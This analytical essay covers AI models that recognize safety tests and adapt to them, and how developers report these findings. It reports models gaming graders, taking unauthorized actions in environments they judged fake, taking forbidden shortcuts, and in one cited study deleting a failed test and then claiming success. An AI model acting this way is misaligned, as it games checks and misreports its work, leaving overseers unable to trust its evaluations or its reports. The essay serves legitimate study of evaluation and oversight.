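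Since then developers have measured several different things.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Share of audit conversations in which the model said it might be in a test | About 13% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Success at puzzles about its own setup, such as how often somebody monitors it | Almost 100% on three puzzles that earlier models could not solve reliably |
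| OpenAI's o3, during training | Share of alignment tests that the model said looked like one | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | How often the model mentioned being tested | "Significantly higher than in prior models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Average score for such remarks on a ten-point scale | "In line with previous models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Share of audit conversations in which the model's internal activity linked test recognition to a choice | 43% |

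The o3 figures come from Apollo Research, as described by 钟 (2026) in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*. They cover a period of training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI found the same growth in reasoning about tests in models newer than o3, and says it has already affected the results of alignment tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

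A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes attempts to measure this, along with experiments in suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, researchers used software that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and it repeatedly encouraged the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the translations described the exchange as a scoring exercise. The good behavior may have been sincere, but the test can't show whether the model would treat a real user the same way.

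Tests of ability have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

None of these findings kept a model off the market, which is defensible because recognizing a test does no harm by itself. But they should lower confidence in the other results, and readers have seen little sign of that. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it told customers that misaligned behavior in its automated assessment was low and referred them to the system card for details. In August it did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which outsiders had caught and its own evaluations had missed. It still released Fable 5.1 the following month.

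### Whether tests make models look better or worse

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of agent safety tests with similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test.

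Their explanation is that models often misidentify what a test is for. Suppose an agent is cleaning up old files and finds a note asking people not to delete one folder. If the agent thinks it is being scored on speed, it may ignore the note, even though the test is whether it follows the note. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered their scores.

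A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, it found cases in which the model regarded its surroundings as fake, saw an opening for an unauthorized action, and took it. Tests would overstate the danger in such cases, unless the model also mistook a real system for a fake one.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. 钟 describes experiments in which later training versions of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they predicted the grader would reward. A model like that would score well on an honesty test if it inferred that the test measured honesty. In a simpler case, a model asked for an odd number answered "4" because leftover data in the test suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers.

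An outside experiment suggests that this now affects a released model. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one test, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

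OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, gives an overview of the company's methods. Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models in training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has other AI agents search for misbehavior. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect.

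That fits the November finding better than it first appears. A model that tries to please the grader will do well when it guesses the purpose of the test and badly when it does not, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct a published score. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between how models behave in tests and in real use, which is probably more useful than counting how often a model mentions a test.

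### How a new test can hide an old problem

The results in the table cannot be put on one graph because some measure remarks about a test, some measure unspoken recognition of one, and others measure the ability to solve puzzles about one's own setup. Developers have good reasons to change their methods, since models learn to stop mentioning what they recognize and old scenarios become easy to spot. But each change starts a new series, so anyone who wants to argue that the problem is getting worse has only one or two comparable figures.

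A new model can recognize a smaller share of tests than the old one did and still be better at recognizing them. Suppose a developer finds in March that its model recognizes 20 percent of tests. The developer then makes the scenarios more realistic, and in September a new model recognizes 12 percent. If the March model would have recognized only 5 percent of the new scenarios, the new model is better at recognizing tests. The developer can find out only by running the March model on the new scenarios.

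Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 gives comparable figures for earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the rates as 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2's rate was about a third higher than that of Opus 5, which was released less than four months earlier, although the two belong to different product lines.

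Comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor can conceal such a rise. A reader would reasonably call 35 percent "in line with" 32, and 36 in line with 35. NASA's engineers similarly judged O-ring damage by whether it was consistent with damage on earlier flights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties," which is useful to know but doesn't indicate how serious the old ones were.

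Developers also report a finding less prominently once it stops changing. Anthropic mentioned Sonnet 5's higher evaluation awareness in that card's executive summary. The executive summary for Mythos 5.1 left the subject out, and the card stated more than 100 pages later that spoken awareness was in line with earlier models. Two months later, Mythos 5.2 had the highest rate of the four models on the new measure.

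cheema complains that even the new figures don't show how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic scored a conversation only if awareness seemed to affect a substantive choice, so 43 percent ought to be alarming. But the choice could have been to behave better, to behave worse, or to word an answer differently. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the rest of the assessment.

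### The case that AI developers are normalizing deviance

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show four conditions that preceded the *Challenger* accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. One is production pressure, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to delay a release. Another is false assurance from earlier success. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. Evaluation awareness weakens that inference further, because the model may have passed by recognizing the test.

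The third condition is structural secrecy. Staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses may record them without the authority to change the outcome. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX that the FAA was supposed to oversee. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied. The expertise needed to check them also accumulates inside the companies.

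The argument about oversight is the easiest to verify, because anyone can read who wrote a policy and who ran a test. The other three arguments depend more on what people inside the companies think. Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with learning. They accept that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, but argue that awareness alone doesn't prevent the drift.

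This concession has some merit. NASA did not publish a report on its eroding seals with every launch. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI said in September it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A company that had come to see the problems as normal would be unlikely to write that.

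To test whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the timing of policy revisions with safety news and competitors' moves, and examining the content of the revisions. Learning should make the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards better defined or stricter. Normalizing deviance should make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses that allow for competition.

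### Two policy revisions

In April 2025, a day before it released o3, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, the policy for its models' most dangerous abilities. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The normalization theory predicts almost exactly this kind of clause. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with that risk through its other policies.

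OpenAI attached conditions to the competition clause. Before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Other parts of the revision seem to reflect learning, such as the new research categories for models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards, behaviors that were becoming more plausible as models improved.

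Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back more capable models until the required safeguards were in place. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its thresholds were hard to apply because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one, and that governments had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In return, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports. It raised its estimate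 of alignment risk in its August 2026 report.

The timing and stated motives of both revisions fit normalization better than learning, because both companies cited competitors. The content of the revisions is mixed. OpenAI added dangers to study. Anthropic replaced a strict promise, which had never required a major sacrifice, with a reporting duty under which it has since published unwelcome news.

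The test also does not clearly separate normalization from an open concession to competition. In Vaughan's theory, people gradually stop seeing a departure from the standard as a departure. Anthropic announced that it was giving up a commitment and explained why, so it plainly knew what it was changing, though critics can call that a bad decision made under production pressure. Normalization would be more likely if, two versions later, nobody at the company remembered the old promise.

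Timing is also weak evidence, because competitive events are common. If rivals released important models at random about once every two weeks, a revision on an arbitrary date would have a 63 percent chance of coming within two weeks after a release. To use timing as evidence, researchers would need many revisions from several companies, coded by people who did not know the dates. OpenAI's competition clause offers a more direct test, because the company must make a public statement whenever it uses the clause.

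### Duties that return on a schedule

Two sets of rules now require developers to report repeatedly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic listed both the California law and the code among the regimes that applied to it.

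| Duty | Source | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Review the published safety framework | SB 53 | At least once a year; the developer must publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report a critical safety incident | SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
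| Update an employee who has raised a concern through the internal channel | SB 53 | Every month |
| Assess whether the safety framework is adequate | EU code | At least every 12 months |
| Update the safety report on the most capable models | EU code | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Report a serious incident | EU code | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then at least every four weeks until it is resolved |

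Duties that recur on a schedule matter most for chronic findings. Evaluation awareness, for example, will probably never cause an incident that the law recognizes. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A quarterly summary is due even if no incident has occurred. The summary also covers internal use, and OpenAI's agents were running inside the company when they attacked Hugging Face.

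The monthly updates address futility more directly than any measure in the hospital studies. Developers must tell an employee who reports a danger how the investigation is going, even if they have no solution to announce. They must also share such reports with their officers and directors every three months. But the channel is open only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it covers only serious dangers or violations of the law. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices an odd message board may not qualify to use it.

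SB 53 will also help with the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because it now requires large developers to give their reasons whenever they materially change their frameworks. Companies will choose the reasons that sound best, but researchers can compare them with what happened in the weeks before the change.

So far the rules' clearest effect is on paperwork. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for both regimes, under which it engages outside evaluators and uses their findings in its launch decisions. It is much harder to tell whether the rules have changed a decision. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027. The code requires developers to publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only when publication is needed to deal with the risks. An official might notice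 the same unresolved finding in four consecutive summaries and ask about it, but the public would not know.

### Public scores and outside evaluators

Public trackers can embarrass a company in front of its customers, and they give readers a reason to look again when a score changes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, shows how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. It is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed what developers do. Gray Swan also runs tests for Anthropic, which is relevant when comparing developers.

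A good score can lead people to think a chronic finding is solved. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat, under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The improvement may be real, but peralice had a similar first impression of Fable 5.2 in November, based on a different set of tests. The model cheated in almost none of the scenarios, and the few cases that the grading software flagged looked like false positives. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used in its own code. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The large improvement appeared only on traps that a model could recognize as traps.

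Counting misbehavior in real work avoids much of the problem of models noticing that they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Severe cases of evading oversight occurred in about 2 percent of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success, and some sessions may have had both. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Repeating the count every few months on similar sessions would show the trend. But somebody still has to define what counts as severe, and few companies publish their sessions.

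Outsiders can also check the tests. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let several independent groups work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months there and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team is allowed to disclose the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not see.

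Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Their short length is also a problem for chronic findings, because a team that leaves after six weeks can show that a test is misleading but won't be there to see whether the next system card accounts for this.

### Whether recurring reports become routine text

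Publishing more safety reports does not necessarily draw more attention to them. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and even specialists, its most likely readers, have started to skip parts. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, says it concentrates on what has changed because these cards are now frequent. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card, takes a similar approach.

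That is a reasonable way to read 200 pages, but it means that a problem has to get worse before anyone discusses it. It also gives the developer considerable influence over what readers notice, because the developer chooses whether to describe a rate as higher or as in line with earlier models. The wording may not be meant to hide anything. Staff who update a long document every two months will naturally keep the previous paragraph if the result is similar, just as staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept the booster joint's old rating in their documents long after the rating had changed.

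The reaction to Mythos 5.2 is some evidence against the objection. Within three days of the release, peralice ran an experiment on the model's awareness and cheema criticized how Anthropic reported that awareness. But both were responding to a new model, and cheema was also responding to a higher figure. The Mythos 5.1 rate of 35 percent might have drawn no comment.

People are less likely to skim a recurring report if its results affect a decision. A developer could run its main safety tests twice for each release, once as usual and once with a line telling the model that it is in a test, and publish both rates. If the rates differed as much as Fable 5.2's 34 and 7 percent, the developer would not be allowed to count that test as evidence for release until it had comparable data from real use. This comparison would miss models that recognize the test without being told, so a small difference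 would not clear a model. A large difference would delay the launch, which would give the people responsible for it a reason to read the report.
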